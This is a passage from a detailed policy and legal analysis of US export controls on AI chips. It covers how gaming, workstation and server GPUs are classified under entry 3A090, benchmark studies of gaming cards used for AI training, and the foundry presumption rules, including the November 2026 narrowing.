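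In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped link speed from its export control test, which brought the A800 and H800 under control. It did so after extensive work with its technical advisory committees, which include industry experts.

If a rule covers only products that have several features at once, a maker can avoid it by changing whichever feature is easiest to change. Nvidia, for example, only had to reduce the H800's link speed, not its computing speed. BIS could instead cover products that have any one of the features. A maker would then have to remove all of them, but the rule would also cover more products that aren't for data centers, such as workstation cards with error correction.

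A better way to weigh each feature is by what a data center customer would lose if the maker changed it. The customer loses nothing if the maker adds a display socket. But replacing passive cooling with large fans may reduce the number of cards that fit in a server, and replacing HBM with GDDR can make a chip much slower at generating text. The phrase "designed or marketed for data centers" allows this judgment because it sets no numerical limit for any feature. However, exporters can't predict the result as easily as they could with the 600-gigabyte limit.

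### When the hardware gives the wrong answer

In 2021 AMD introduced the Radeon PRO V620, a passive server card with 32 GB of memory, for cloud gaming and similar graphics work. Anyone who took the missing fan as a sign of AI use would be wrong. But cloud gaming sites count as data centers, so the missing fan gives the right answer to the question in 3A090. (The V620 has a TPP of only about 650 and is outside the entry anyway.)

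In the opposite case, a buyer refits a gaming card for a server. Suppose an exporter lawfully sends RTX 4090s to China under License Exception NAC, and the buyer replaces their fans with blowers and installs eight cards in each server. The original fans were accurate evidence of how Nvidia had designed the cards, even though they suggested a different use from the buyer's. Refitting the cards does not make the earlier export unlawful, unless the exporter knew about a planned use that required a license.

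A workshop that refits RTX 4090 cards and sells them to data centers has arguably designed a new product and has certainly marketed one, so it could no longer rely on NAC or ACA to transfer the cards to someone else in China. An inspector who finds a two-slot RTX 4090 with a blower and 48 GB of memory therefore has good reason to ask who built it. The inspector could not tell from the card's basic specifications, because the chip is the same.

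Honest mistakes about what a product was designed for are likely when it fits more than one setting. A fanless card may be designed for a sealed industrial computer or a medical scanner that supplies its own airflow, and a floor-standing office server may use a card with a fan. In these cases, and for workstation cards that also fit in servers, an exporter needs the maker's installation guide or test records.

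### How well gaming cards work in groups

These features matter to BIS mainly because gaming cards can be useful for AI in large numbers. Several teams tested groups of these cards in 2025 and 2026, and the results depended heavily on how the software divided the work among the cards.

Tensor parallelism splits the calculations within each layer of a model across chips, which must exchange results at every layer and so need fast links. In pipeline parallelism, each chip handles a group of layers and passes much less data to the next chip. In data parallelism, each chip has its own copy of the model, processes different examples and regularly combines its updates with those from the other chips. Gaming cards work best with pipeline or data parallelism, or when each card runs a separate job.

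The *LLMQ* paper contains the most direct comparison with server cards. Schultheis and Alistarh trained models on four RTX 4090s and on four L40S cards, which have similar chips and also lack NVLink. Using 8-bit arithmetic where possible, they measured the number of tokens (words or parts of words) that each group processed per second:

| Model size, in parameters | Four RTX 4090s | Four L40S cards | Gaming cards' share of the server cards' speed |
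|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 181,000 | 191,000 | 95% |
| 7 billion | 16,500 | 21,000 | 79% |
| 14 billion | 7,800 | 10,000 | 78% |
| 32 billion | 3,400 | 4,200 | 81% |

The L40S cards never reached their full speed, apparently because of limits on heat or power, so better cooling might have widened their lead over the gaming cards. The gaming cards also relied on communication software that the team wrote for them. With Nvidia's standard library, the gaming cards processed 4,300 tokens per second on the 14-billion-parameter model, compared with 9,500 for the L40S cards. The custom software raised the gaming cards' speed from about 45 percent of the L40S cards' speed to almost 80 percent.

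The RoundPipe paper compares eight RTX 4090 gaming cards with eight A800s, whose links are about six times as fast, for fine-tuning five models with 1.7 to 235 billion parameters. Using RoundPipe, the gaming cards reached at least 76 percent of the speed of the best existing software on the A800s. The 4090 server cost $2.32 an hour and the A800 server cost $8.16, so even at 76 percent of the speed, the gaming cards did the same work for about 63 percent less money.

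This comparison favors the gaming cards because only they had the new software, RoundPipe. RoundPipe also made the A800s up to 47 percent faster on the larger models. It keeps most of the model in the server's ordinary memory, and used up to about 750 GB of it. For the largest model, the team trained only a small set of added parameters.

*Puro-2B* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test with newer cards. The team trained a language model with 2 billion parameters from scratch on RTX 5090s, with eight cards in each server and a fast data-center network between the servers. They started with 24 cards and later used 96. Training took 17.6 days and 22,514 card-hours, which they valued at about $6,900.

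The smaller group of cards ran at about 73 percent of its theoretical peak speed, which is high for any chip. With 96 cards, the speed per card fell by 19 percent, partly because the cards spent more time combining results. The team also changed the driver software so that cards could exchange data directly, which nearly doubled the communication speed between eight cards in one server. It concluded that Nvidia blocks direct exchange on gaming cards through software, not hardware. The slow link in a gaming card is therefore partly a product decision by Nvidia. This supports the view that Nvidia did not intend the card for data centers, but a limit set in software is also easier for a buyer to remove.

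*Puro-2B* calculates that an RTX 5090 provides about 2.7 times as much computing per dollar as an H200. The calculation uses the team's own estimated cost of $0.31 an hour for the RTX 5090, spread over five years, and a public rental price of $4.00 an hour for the H200, which presumably includes the rental company's profit. Other users might not get RTX 5090s as cheaply, because the team found no widely available rental market for them, which it attributed to Nvidia's license terms. The paper also acknowledges that its model was small enough to avoid tensor parallelism.

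Older training methods can work very badly on gaming cards. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Block Coordinate Descent for Cost-Effective LLM Model Training*, tested a method that updates one part of a model at a time. Training a 7-billion-parameter model this way cost about 33 percent as much as the usual method on A100 and A800 clusters, but only 2.6 percent as much on clusters of RTX 4090 gaming cards. The saving on the RTX 4090s is so large mainly because the usual method must have been extremely inefficient on them.

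Other evidence comes from running finished models, which many data centers do more often than training. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PipeMax*, ran a 70-billion-parameter model on eight RTX 5090 gaming cards and on eight L20s, which are server cards without NVLink. Their software combined pipeline parallelism with storage in ordinary memory and processed up to 2.51 times as much text as vLLM, a widely used program. They also tested a server with H100s, but on a different model, so the results don't show how far behind the gaming cards were.

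Adding cards helps much less when every layer is split across them. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) found that a second gaming card made inference only 1.14 to 1.57 times as fast. Jiang and colleagues measured the effect of links more directly by running the same chips with fast links and with simulated slow ones. Eight chips with fast links processed a long prompt 5.8 times as fast as one chip, but only 2.2 times as fast with slow links. Across all their main tests, slow links reduced output by 23.5 to 67.4 percent. They used chips from Tenstorrent, which employs one of the authors, and simulated an ordinary network between servers, so the loss may differ for gaming cards in a single server.

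A single gaming card can train a model faster than an older server card. In *Asuka-FM* (2026), an RTX 4090 completed a training step for an image model in 308 milliseconds, while an A40 took 608. But the A40 is from the previous generation, and a test of one card doesn't involve interconnect.

Gaming cards are clearly useful for training small models, fine-tuning larger ones and running models that fit in one server. The evidence that they are useful for training the largest models is much weaker. The largest of these tests used 96 cards, and no team compared a large group of gaming cards with an equally large group of current server chips on the same model.

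In the earlier example, a European operator rents 4,000 RTX 5080s to a Chinese company. The company could divide them into 500 eight-card servers, each running its own copy of a model, so slow links between servers would hardly matter. Each server would have 128 GB of graphics memory, enough for many useful models. Training one very large model across all 4,000 cards would be much harder, because each card has only half the memory of an RTX 5090 and the group would be more than 40 times as large as the one that trained Puro-2B.

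## Where professional workstation cards fall

Professional workstation cards often use the same dies as top gaming cards, but they add error correction, more memory, and drivers that the maker has tested with professional software. They can cost several times as much. These cards are the hardest products to classify under 3A090 because they share many features with server cards, but their makers sell them mainly for use at a desk.

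The figures below come from Nvidia's datasheets, with the advertised speeds halved to remove the effect of sparsity. "Exception" means that License Exception NAC or ACA can cover the card.

| Card | Dense speed, in trillions of operations per second | TPP | Die area, in mm² | Performance density | If for data centers | If not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A6000 | 154.9 at 16 bits | 2,478 | 628.4 | 3.9 | 3A090.b, exception | Outside 3A090 |
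| RTX 5000 Ada | 522.2 at 8 bits | 4,178 | 608.5 | 6.9 | 3A090.a, license | Outside 3A090 |
| RTX 5880 Ada | 554.2 at 8 bits | 4,434 | 608.5 | 7.3 | 3A090.a, license | Outside 3A090 |
| RTX 6000 Ada | 728.5 at 8 bits | 5,828 | 608.5 | 9.6 | 3A090.a, license | 3A090.a, exception |
| RTX PRO 5000 Blackwell | 1,032 at 4 bits | 4,128 | 750 | 5.5 | 3A090.b, exception | Outside 3A090 |
| RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Max-Q | 1,755.5 at 4 bits | 7,022 | 750 | 9.4 | 3A090.a, license | 3A090.a, exception |
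| RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Workstation | 2,000 at 4 bits | 8,000 | 750 | 10.7 | 3A090.a, license | 3A090.a, exception |

The RTX 5000 Ada and the newer RTX PRO 5000 have almost the same TPP, but misclassifying the Ada card would be more serious. The RTX PRO 5000 has a larger die with more than two fifths of its processing cores switched off, which brings its performance density below 5.92. If BIS decided that both cards were designed or marketed for data centers, exporters could still use a license exception for the RTX PRO 5000 but would have needed a license for the RTX 5000 Ada.

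### Data center, consumer or neither

The Bureau of Industry and Security's NAC guidance distinguishes products by "datacenter or consumer use," but the RTX 5000 Ada is a workstation card, intended for neither. An official who had to choose between the two would probably group it with data center cards, because most of its buyers are companies.

That approach has some merit. BIS introduced NAC as an exception for "consumer-grade" chips and published the guidance within weeks of the 2023 rule taking effect, so the wording probably reflects what officials intended. Workstation cards are also more useful for AI than most gaming cards. The RTX 5880 Ada has 48 GB of memory, three times as much as the RTX 5080, so four of them can hold a model that would need twelve RTX 5080s.

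However, the text of the exclusion does not support treating everything outside the consumer market as a data-center product, because it does not mention consumers. The Bureau of Industry and Security used the word "consumer" elsewhere in the same rule, when it made two weaker categories of chips and computers eligible for an existing license exception for consumer communication devices, and it could have limited the exclusion in the same way. This reading would also have odd results for chips in cars and factory robots.

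A court probably wouldn't give the guidance much weight. In *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), the Supreme Court held that judges should defer to an agency's reading of its own rule only if the rule is genuinely ambiguous and the reading is an official, considered one. "Datacenters" may be ambiguous in borderline cases, but no one could reasonably read it to mean "anywhere except a home". A few words in a list of documents to attach are also a weak basis for changing a rule.

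A workstation card can qualify for the exclusion without being a consumer product. But calling it "professional" does not help the exporter, because many professional cards are for servers.

### The RTX Ada cards

The RTX 6000 Ada falls under 3A090.a regardless of how Nvidia markets it, because its TPP is above 4,800. The classification of the RTX 5000 Ada and the RTX 5880 Ada depends on whether they are designed or marketed for data centers.

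Nvidia seems to have designed the RTX 5880 Ada around the exclusion. It released the card in January 2024, about seven weeks after the 2023 rule took effect. The card has the same die and memory as the RTX 6000 Ada but 14,080 active cores instead of 18,176, which lowers the TPP by 24 percent and brings it under 4,800. With a density of 7.3, the card would still be in 3A090.a if it were designed or marketed for data centers, so making it slower makes sense under 3A090 only if Nvidia believed that a workstation card could use the exclusion. BIS does not appear to have objected publicly since then, but this is weak evidence that it agrees, because exporters who rely on the exclusion don't have to notify the agency.

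Nvidia's reports to investors also suggest that it does not regard its workstation cards as data-center products. Its annual report for fiscal 2025 lists professional visualization, the market for workstation graphics, separately from both gaming and data centers. In October 2023, the US government told Nvidia that the new license requirement would apply immediately to data-center products with a TPP of 4,800 or more. Nvidia named the A100, A800, H100, H800 and L40S as the affected products. It did not name the RTX 6000 Ada, which was already on sale and has almost the same TPP as the L40S, so it apparently did not consider that card a data-center product. A week earlier, Nvidia had also left the card off a list of products affected by the rule as a whole, although that list included the slower RTX 4090. But Nvidia said the list was incomplete, so an exporter cannot use it to show that a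 card is uncontrolled.

Other evidence suggests that Nvidia expected some of these cards to end up in servers. Its documentation for virtual GPU software, which divides one card among several remote users, lists all three Ada cards as supported. Companies normally run this software on servers, often in data centers. To use it with these cards, an administrator first has to turn off their display outputs with a tool that Nvidia supplies. All three cards are also two slots wide and have blowers, so they fit well side by side. Exporters of these cards also can't cite the ban on data center use in the GeForce driver license.

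The two court cases on "designed" give different answers for these cards. Under the test in *Hoffman Estates*, the RTX 5000 Ada and RTX 5880 Ada would probably not count as designed for data centers, since their main use is at a desk and Nvidia sells other cards with the same die for servers. Under *Lachman*, a planned second use is enough if the product can serve it. An exporter could reply that supporting software is not the same as designing a card for it, or that a server for twenty architects in an office is not a data center. Those arguments are reasonable, but a company shipping several million dollars' worth of cards to China should prepare them before any investigation.

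### Three editions of the RTX PRO 6000

Nvidia sells the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell in a Workstation Edition, a lower-power Max-Q Workstation Edition and a Server Edition. All three have the same GB202 die and 96 GB of memory. *NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition*, a product page from PNY, which sells Nvidia's professional cards, lists 24,064 processing cores, the same number as in the other two.

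The Server Edition is a data-center product on almost any evidence. Nvidia lists it under "Data center GPU" in its announcement of the series, and the other two under "Desktop GPUs". In the datasheet, Nvidia promises AI and graphics performance "for the data center". Nvidia (2025) announced in August that Cisco, Dell and other companies would put the card in standard rack servers. Its TPP is about 8,000, so it needs a license.

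The Workstation Edition has the same TPP, so it also falls under 3A090.a. If the Server Edition's marketing counted against the Workstation Edition, the card would become ineligible for License Exceptions NAC and ACA, but its classification would stay the same.

The Bureau of Industry and Security asks for the model name or number in each NAC notification and recommends covering only one model, which supports judging the editions separately. Nvidia also describes the two products differently, in ways that match how each card is cooled. Its page for the series says the Server Edition was designed for servers with several cards and passive cooling, and the Workstation Edition for workstations with a single card. On a separate page, Nvidia calls the Workstation Edition the most powerful desktop GPU ever made.

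The Max-Q edition is harder to classify. It has a blower and draws 300 watts, half as much as the standard card, and Nvidia promotes it for workstations that hold up to four cards. The same features would suit a server. Nvidia still labels it a desktop card, but an exporter could not use its cooling as evidence that it was not designed for data centers, as it could with the standard edition.

Sellers blur the distinction when they advertise the whole family together. Exxact, which builds computers for AI and research, offers the RTX PRO Blackwell line "in our workstations and servers". That may just mean that it puts the Server Edition in servers and the other cards in workstations. If Exxact put Max-Q cards in rack servers, that would probably affect only its own exports. Even Nvidia's announcement covers desktops, laptops and data centers in one sentence, so an exporter should send BIS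 the datasheet for the specific edition.

Journalists don't always distinguish the editions either. HotHardware's *How NVIDIA Allegedly Plans To Dodge Blackwell AI Chip Export Restrictions*, citing Reuters, reported that Nvidia planned a slower RTX PRO 6000 for China. It called the card "server-class" but pictured the Max-Q Workstation Edition.

How fast a card like that can be without falling under 3A090 can depend on whether it is designed or marketed for data centers. On a die of 750 square millimeters, a data-center chip is outside 3A090 only if its TPP is below 2,400. From 2,400 it is in 3A090.b, and at 4,440 its performance density reaches 5.92, which moves it to 3A090.a. A workstation chip on the same die stays outside the entry until its TPP reaches 4,800. Nvidia could therefore sell a card with up to twice the performance, without any license or notice under 3A090, if it could show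 that the card was not designed or marketed for data centers.

### Die, chip or card

Whether the Server Edition affects the others also depends on whether "designed or marketed for data centers" applies to the bare die, the packaged chip that contains it or the finished card.

The performance limits apply to the packaged chip, so packaging a die can change its classification. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), entry 3A090 covers "integrated circuits", and an exporter adds up the performance of all the processing units on the circuit. The bureau had warned a month earlier that customers could order chips below the limits and later have another company package them into products that exceed them.

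Suppose a gaming company has two dies, each with a TPP of 2,400 and an area of 400 square millimeters. If it puts them in one package, the chip has a TPP of 4,800 and doesn't qualify for the exclusion. If it packages them separately and solders both chips to one card, each chip still has a TPP of 2,400 and qualifies. The card's total doesn't matter, because 4A090 covers assemblies with chips "any of which" meets the limits.

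In 2025 the Chinese company Maxsun announced a graphics card with two of Intel's Arc Pro B60 chips. Each chip performs 197 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, which gives it a TPP of 1,576. The two chips together have a TPP of 3,152, but the card is outside both 3A090 and 4A090 because neither chip reaches the lowest threshold of 1,600.

The text is less clear about purpose. The exclusion refers to "items" in an entry that covers integrated circuits, so the most literal reading is that the packaged chip must not be for data centers. On that reading, the RTX PRO 6000 Workstation Edition may not qualify, because Nvidia puts essentially the same chip in the Server Edition. The RTX 5000 Ada has a stronger case because its chip has a different number of active cores from the one in Nvidia's server cards, so Nvidia has at least configured it for a different product.

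But buyers rarely see a packaged chip without its card, and Nvidia publishes no brochure for the GB202 alone. The datasheets that BIS asks for describe cards. The note that keeps an excluded chip's card out of 4A090 also ties the card's classification to the chip's. It would be strange if an exporter had to look at the card to learn what the chip was for and then ignore the differences between cards. Judging purpose by the finished card therefore seems the better reading, though the text does not require it.

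That argument works only for finished cards. If a company ships loose GB202 chips with 24,064 active cores to a board factory, the factory could use them in any of the three editions. Unless the contract and part numbers show that they are for workstation cards, the exporter should treat them as data-center chips.

### AMD and Intel

AMD uses letters to distinguish some of its professional cards. The Radeon PRO W series is for workstations, and the V series, including the V620, is for servers. In its annual report for 2023, AMD grouped the V series with its data center products and described the main Radeon PRO family as cards for desktop and mobile workstations.

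Even a card's performance density can be uncertain, as it is for AMD's Radeon PRO W7900. The card performs 122.6 trillion dense operations per second at 16 bits, which gives a TPP of 1,962. Its chip has one large die for calculations and six small ones that hold cache memory and connections to the main memory. All seven have non-planar transistors. If the small dies count as logic dies, the density is about 3.7 and the chip meets the limits of 3A090.b. If they count only as memory, the density is about 6.4 and the chip meets the limits of 3A090.a. BIS's guidance on measuring die area does not address separate cache dies like these. An exporter does not have to resolve the question if the card is not designed or marketed for data centers.

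AMD's Radeon AI PRO R9700 raises the same issue as the RTX PRO 6000, with more at stake. It has a TPP of about 3,060 and a density of 8.6, so it needs a license if it is designed or marketed for data centers and is outside 3A090 if it is not. AMD promotes the standard, blower-cooled card for workstations with up to four cards, and also lists a fanless version, the R9700S. An exporter would find it hard to claim the exclusion for the fanless card. If the fanless card's purpose also counted against the standard card, thousands of cards would go from no control under 3A090 to a license requirement.

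Intel identifies some cards as data center products in their names. The Data Center GPU Flex 170 uses the same die as the Arc A770 gaming card and has a TPP of roughly 2,000. Its name alone is enough to keep it in 3A090.b, while the A770 is outside. The Arc Pro B60 is the easiest workstation card to classify because its TPP of 1,576 is too low for either tier, even if Intel advertised it for data centers. A version 2 percent faster, however, would cross the lowest threshold.

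Chip makers also publish tables of ECCNs, which can reveal a maker's view of a card even without an explanation. For example, if a table lists the RTX 5880 Ada outside 3A090, the maker must have concluded that the card is not designed or marketed for data centers, because its performance is high enough for 3A090 to cover it otherwise. A distributor can cite that conclusion as evidence, but BIS does not have to accept it.

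### Server chips in deskside computers

Some deskside computers present the opposite problem because they contain a data center chip. Nvidia announced the current DGX Station in March 2025 for people who develop AI models in an office or laboratory. It has a GB300, a combined processor and AI chip that Nvidia also installs in large server racks. Its advertised speed is up to 20,000 trillion operations per second at 4 bits. Half that speed would still give a TPP of 40,000, more than eight times the limit for the exclusion.

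The computer is therefore controlled, and the only question is whether an exporter could use license exception NAC or ACA. Neither exception covers a data-center product this fast, but an exporter could argue that the relevant product is the whole computer, which Nvidia clearly intends for offices. Nvidia advertised an earlier DGX Station, with four A100 chips, as a server-grade system that did not need a data center's power or cooling.

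BIS would have good reasons to reject the argument that a desktop case qualifies the computer for a license exception. The computer is in 4A090 only because of its chip, which Nvidia designed for data centers. If a desktop case were enough, a company could put server chips in desktop cases, ship them under an exception and let the buyer remove the chips. Nvidia told investors in October 2023 that the license requirement also applied to systems containing the affected chips, and gave its DGX computers as an example.

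An exporter who argues that the RTX PRO 6000 Workstation Edition should be judged only as a finished product would have to explain why the same argument fails for the DGX Station. The best answer is probably that the card's GB202 chip has a large market outside data centers, including the RTX 5090 gaming card, whereas nearly all GB300s go into server racks. That distinction is sensible, but BIS has not written it into the rule.

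Nvidia's A800 40GB Active is a workstation card with a version of the A100 chip. It could qualify for a license exception if judged as a workstation card, but it needs a license if judged by its chip. The chip is the stronger evidence because Nvidia made the A100 for data centers.

The smaller DGX Spark is easier to classify and should be outside 3A090. Its advertised speed of 1,000 trillion operations per second at 4 bits gives a TPP of about 2,000, and Nvidia designed its chip for desktop machines. Nvidia does market the Spark as a place to develop a model before moving that model to a data center, but the move happens after the customer has finished using the Spark.

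### What an exporter can conclude

| Product | Reasonably safe conclusion | What only BIS can settle |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 5000 Ada, RTX 5880 Ada | They meet the limits of 3A090.a | Whether the exclusion applies |
| RTX 6000 Ada | In 3A090.a | Whether an exception is available |
| RTX A6000, RTX PRO 5000 | In 3A090.b at worst | Whether they are outside 3A090 altogether |
| RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition | In 3A090.a, license required | Nothing |
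| RTX PRO 6000 Workstation Edition | In 3A090.a, exception probably available | Whether the shared chip rules out an exception |
| RTX PRO 6000 Max-Q | In 3A090.a | Whether an exception is available |
| Radeon PRO W7900 | Outside 3A090 if AMD sells it only for workstations | Which tier it would be in if it were for data centers |
| Radeon AI PRO R9700 | Meets the limits of 3A090.a | Whether the fanless version affects the standard card |
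| Arc Pro B60 | Outside 3A090 at its advertised speed | Nothing |
| A800 40GB Active | In 3A090.a; treat as needing a license | Whether purpose depends on the card or the chip |
| DGX Station | Under control; treat as needing a license | Whether an office computer with a server chip can use an exception |

None of this matters for an ordinary sale to a French company in France, now that BIS has repealed the worldwide license requirement.

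The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replies to each NAC notification within 25 days, before the goods ship, although its approval protects only the exporter who asked. BIS does no such check on shipments under ACA or on cards that an exporter treats as outside 3A090. An exporter sending RTX 5880 Adas to China therefore has the most to gain from a formal ruling, because it needs no permission under 3A090 if it is right about the exclusion but needs a license for every card if it is wrong.

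A license to export to China is at least possible for most of these products, because every workstation card here is well below the limits that the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) set in January for case-by-case review. The DGX Station is far above the limit on TPP, so an application to export one to China would still face a presumption of denial.

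## The presumption that chips from a foundry are for data centers

A foundry has to classify a chip before there is any finished hardware, datasheet or advertising, all of which a distributor can use to judge a workstation card. The foundry receives another company's design file, builds the circuits on wafers (discs of silicon that hold many dies) and ships them, often to a separate company for packaging, and the customer may not have named the product yet.

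Since January 2025, BIS has required foundries to presume that an advanced logic chip falls under 3A090.a and is designed or marketed for data centers, unless they can show otherwise in one of three ways. Before then, BIS expected foundries to work out what such a chip was for. The presumption also applies to outsourced assembly and test companies (OSATs), which package and test the chips foundries make.

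### Why BIS stopped relying on the customer's word

The rule followed a large diversion of chips to Huawei, the Chinese technology company, which had been under a strict US export ban since 2020. The House Select Committee on China (2026) described the case in a letter from its chairman, John Moolenaar, to BIS. Sophgo, a Chinese design company, ordered about $500 million worth of wafers from the Taiwanese foundry TSMC as if they were for its own products, then passed them on to Huawei. In October 2024 TechInsights, a company that takes chips apart, found that TSMC had made an important die inside Huawei's Ascend AI processors.

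In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave foundries a warning sign that a chip probably needed a license: more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). BIS later concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also meet the 3A090 limits, but the warning sign didn't cover them. It also didn't cover dies that an outsourced semiconductor assembly and test (OSAT) company would later combine into a faster chip.

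A foundry could not easily check what customers told it. Its contracts might forbid it to analyze a customer's design file, and even with the file, it is hard to tell how fast the finished chip will be. BIS therefore based the presumption on two things that the companies making the chip can verify. The foundry always knows which manufacturing process it used, and the foundry and the OSAT can together work out the number of transistors.

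### Which chips the presumption covers

The presumption covers every "applicable advanced logic integrated circuit", which means a logic chip made at the "16/14 nanometer node" or below, or with non-planar transistors. A node is a generation of manufacturing technology. The definition has no minimum speed or size, so it includes chips for phones, cars and home routers as well as AI chips. Phones have contained 14-nanometer chips since 2015.

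Foundries must presume both that such a chip meets the limits of 3A090.a and that it is for data centers. Without the second presumption, a foundry could still argue that the chip was for gaming and qualified for the non-datacenter exclusion. The second presumption also rules out License Exceptions NAC and ACA.

A customer's brochure marketing the chip for gaming does not rebut the presumption either. The Bureau of Industry and Security does not let a foundry or OSAT rely on a statement from the customer or anyone else, except through one of the three routes. Two of those routes depend on the chip's transistor count, and the other depends on who designed it. So evidence of the chip's purpose is not enough on its own to rebut the presumption that it is for data centers.

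The presumption applies only to foundries and OSATs. A designer or distributor that later exports the same chip classifies it in the ordinary way. A gaming chip can therefore count as a data-center chip when the foundry ships it to the designer but fall outside 3A090 when the designer ships it to a shop. It is odd for a chip's classification to depend on who exports it, but the foundry usually knows less about the product than later sellers do, and it is the last company that can refuse to make the chip.

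### Figures from a trusted designer

The first way to overcome the presumption is for an approved or authorized designer to supply the chip's TPP and performance density. A datasheet is enough if it indicates that the chip is not in 3A090.a. This route has no limit on the number of transistors. Apple can use it for the M3 Max, a laptop processor with 92 billion transistors, because Apple is an approved designer.

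BIS's original list of approved designers had 33 companies, including Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm and the Taiwanese company MediaTek. Others can apply to a committee of US agencies, which considers their compliance record, their relationships with other companies and their ability to prevent diversion. Applicants must agree to inspections by US officials. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country are not eligible.

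An authorized designer does not need this vetting in advance. It must be headquartered in Taiwan or in Country Group A:1 or A:5, which consist mostly of US allies and partners, and have no location or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. It must also agree to give the foundry information that the foundry reports to BIS every quarter. The report includes a form with 21 questions about the designer, such as whether it lacks a website, is ordering more chips than a company of its size would need, or is paying above the market price. The foundry must resolve every "yes" before going ahead.

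This route works well for a chip that is too slow for 3A090.a, but the wording is awkward for a fast gaming chip. Nvidia's figures for the RTX 5080, for example, would not show that the card is excluded. The sensible reading is that an approved designer can rely on the exclusion and say so in its statement, since an excluded chip is not in 3A090.a. But in the note BIS asks only for the two figures, so a careful foundry would also want a written statement about the chip's purpose.

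The designer's status can still help when chips do fall under 3A090.a. License Exception ACM, which Morrison Foerster says is still in force, lets foundries send such chips without a license to private companies outside Macau and the D:5 countries for further production. Under the 2025 text, an approved or authorized company must have designed the chips.

Authorized status was meant to be temporary. Designers could originally hold it until April 13, 2026. After that, only those that had applied to become approved would keep it, and only for 180 days. Days before the deadline, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to December 31, 2026. BIS said that companies needed more time to apply and that it needed more time to process applications. It expected the extension to produce 20 more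 approved designers.

Read literally, the extended rule lets late applicants keep their authorized status until a later date than early ones. The 180 days run from the application date, so a company that applied on September 1, 2026, would lose its status at the end of February 2027, while one that waits until December 31 would keep it until June 29. BIS's summary of the extension suggests that it meant everyone's 180 days to start after December 31, which would be fairer. A designer that applied early should ask BIS which reading it uses, before the designer's foundry has to stop shipping.

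### Counting transistors in the finished package

The other two routes do not require a trusted designer. In one, the foundry packages the chip at a site outside Macau and the D:5 countries and attests to the number of transistors in the finished package. In the other, an approved OSAT packages the chip and makes the attestation. BIS's original list had 24 approved OSATs, including the large packagers ASE and Amkor. TSMC and Samsung are also on it because they package chips as well as make them.

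The limit depends on the date of the shipment and on whether the package contains HBM:

| Shipment completed in | With HBM | Without HBM |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 or 2026 | Below 30 billion | Below 30 billion |
| 2027 | Below 30 billion | Below 35 billion |
| 2028 | Below 30 billion | Not stated; below 30 billion if read literally |
| 2029 or later | Below 30 billion | Below 40 billion |

The gap in 2028 is probably a drafting mistake. BIS is very unlikely to have meant to raise the limit to 35 billion, lower it for a year and then raise it to 40 billion.

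The transistor count covers all the advanced logic dies in the package, so a customer cannot avoid the limit by splitting a large design into several chiplets. Memory dies do not count. For each die, the company can multiply the area by the most transistors the manufacturing process can fit in a square millimeter. This usually overestimates the count, because few designs fill the whole die that densely. If the result is over the limit, the company can instead use standard design software to estimate the number from the layout file.

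Passing the count test removes only the presumption. If the foundry knows from other evidence that the chip is in 3A090.a, it still has to follow the rules for that entry. The chip could also be in 3A090.b, which the presumption does not cover.

### A phone chip and a gaming chip

Suppose a small company that is neither approved nor authorized orders two chips from a foundry in Taiwan, which sends them to an approved OSAT in South Korea. Neither chip has HBM.

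The phone chip has an area of 110 square millimeters, and the process can fit 170 million transistors in each square millimeter. The quick method gives 110 × 170 million = 18.7 billion, which is well below 30 billion. The OSAT can attest to that figure without opening the layout file.

The gaming chip is the hypothetical chip from earlier, with a TPP of 2,400 and an area of 400 square millimeters. On a process with 120 million transistors per square millimeter, the quick method gives 48 billion transistors. The actual count, from the layout file, is 38 billion. That is still too many in 2026 and 2027, but it will be low enough from 2029.

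Until November 2026, the designer's country made no difference to these results. It does now:

| Location of the designer and its parent | Phone chip | Gaming chip |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | Overcomes the presumption | Presumed to be for data centers until 2029 |
| Malaysia, before November 19, 2026 | Overcomes the presumption | Presumed to be for data centers |
| Malaysia, since November 19, 2026 | Presumed to be for data centers | Presumed to be for data centers |

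The Canadian company could also become an authorized designer and supply its own figures for both chips. The Malaysian company does not have that option, because Malaysia is not in Group A:1 or A:5. It would have to apply for approval.

### The November 2026 narrowing

The rule that introduced the control on remote access also made the change for Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security said it was reducing the routes for designers in destinations where advanced chips need a license. It wanted oversight of companies from certain countries that use advanced factories in third countries.

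According to *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), a report in the South Korean newspaper *Electronic Times*, a transistor count from the foundry or the OSAT is no longer enough if the designer or its ultimate parent is in Group D:1, D:4 or D:5, or in one of the five countries that the rule added to the license requirement. Such a designer can use only the route for approved and authorized designers. According to the report, the aim is to stop Chinese investors from setting up front companies in Southeast Asia and ordering AI chips in pieces that each stay below the transistor limit.

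Designers in China are affected most, because they cannot become approved or authorized. Xiaomi's XRING O1, a phone chip announced in 2025 and made by TSMC, has about 19 billion transistors, so an approved OSAT could have cleared it by counting them. According to 이, a foundry must now treat such a chip as a data-center chip regardless of its transistor count, and would need a license to supply it.

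The change's effect on some U.S. partners is less clear. Israel, which has many chip designers, is in Group D:4 but is exempt from the license requirement for 3A090 chips. If the narrowing depends on the license requirement, as BIS's summary suggests, Israeli companies keep all the routes they had. If it depends only on the country groups, as in 이's description, they lose two.

*Malaysian chip designers eye new business through Japanese foundry Rapidus* (Tan, 2026) reports that in October 2026, Malaysian chip designers joined a group of companies working with Rapidus, which is developing a 2-nanometer process. Any chip they design for that process will be an applicable advanced logic chip. Unless they become approved designers, Rapidus will have to presume that their chips are for data centers, even if the chips are for cameras or washing machines.

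### Where a presumed chip needs a license

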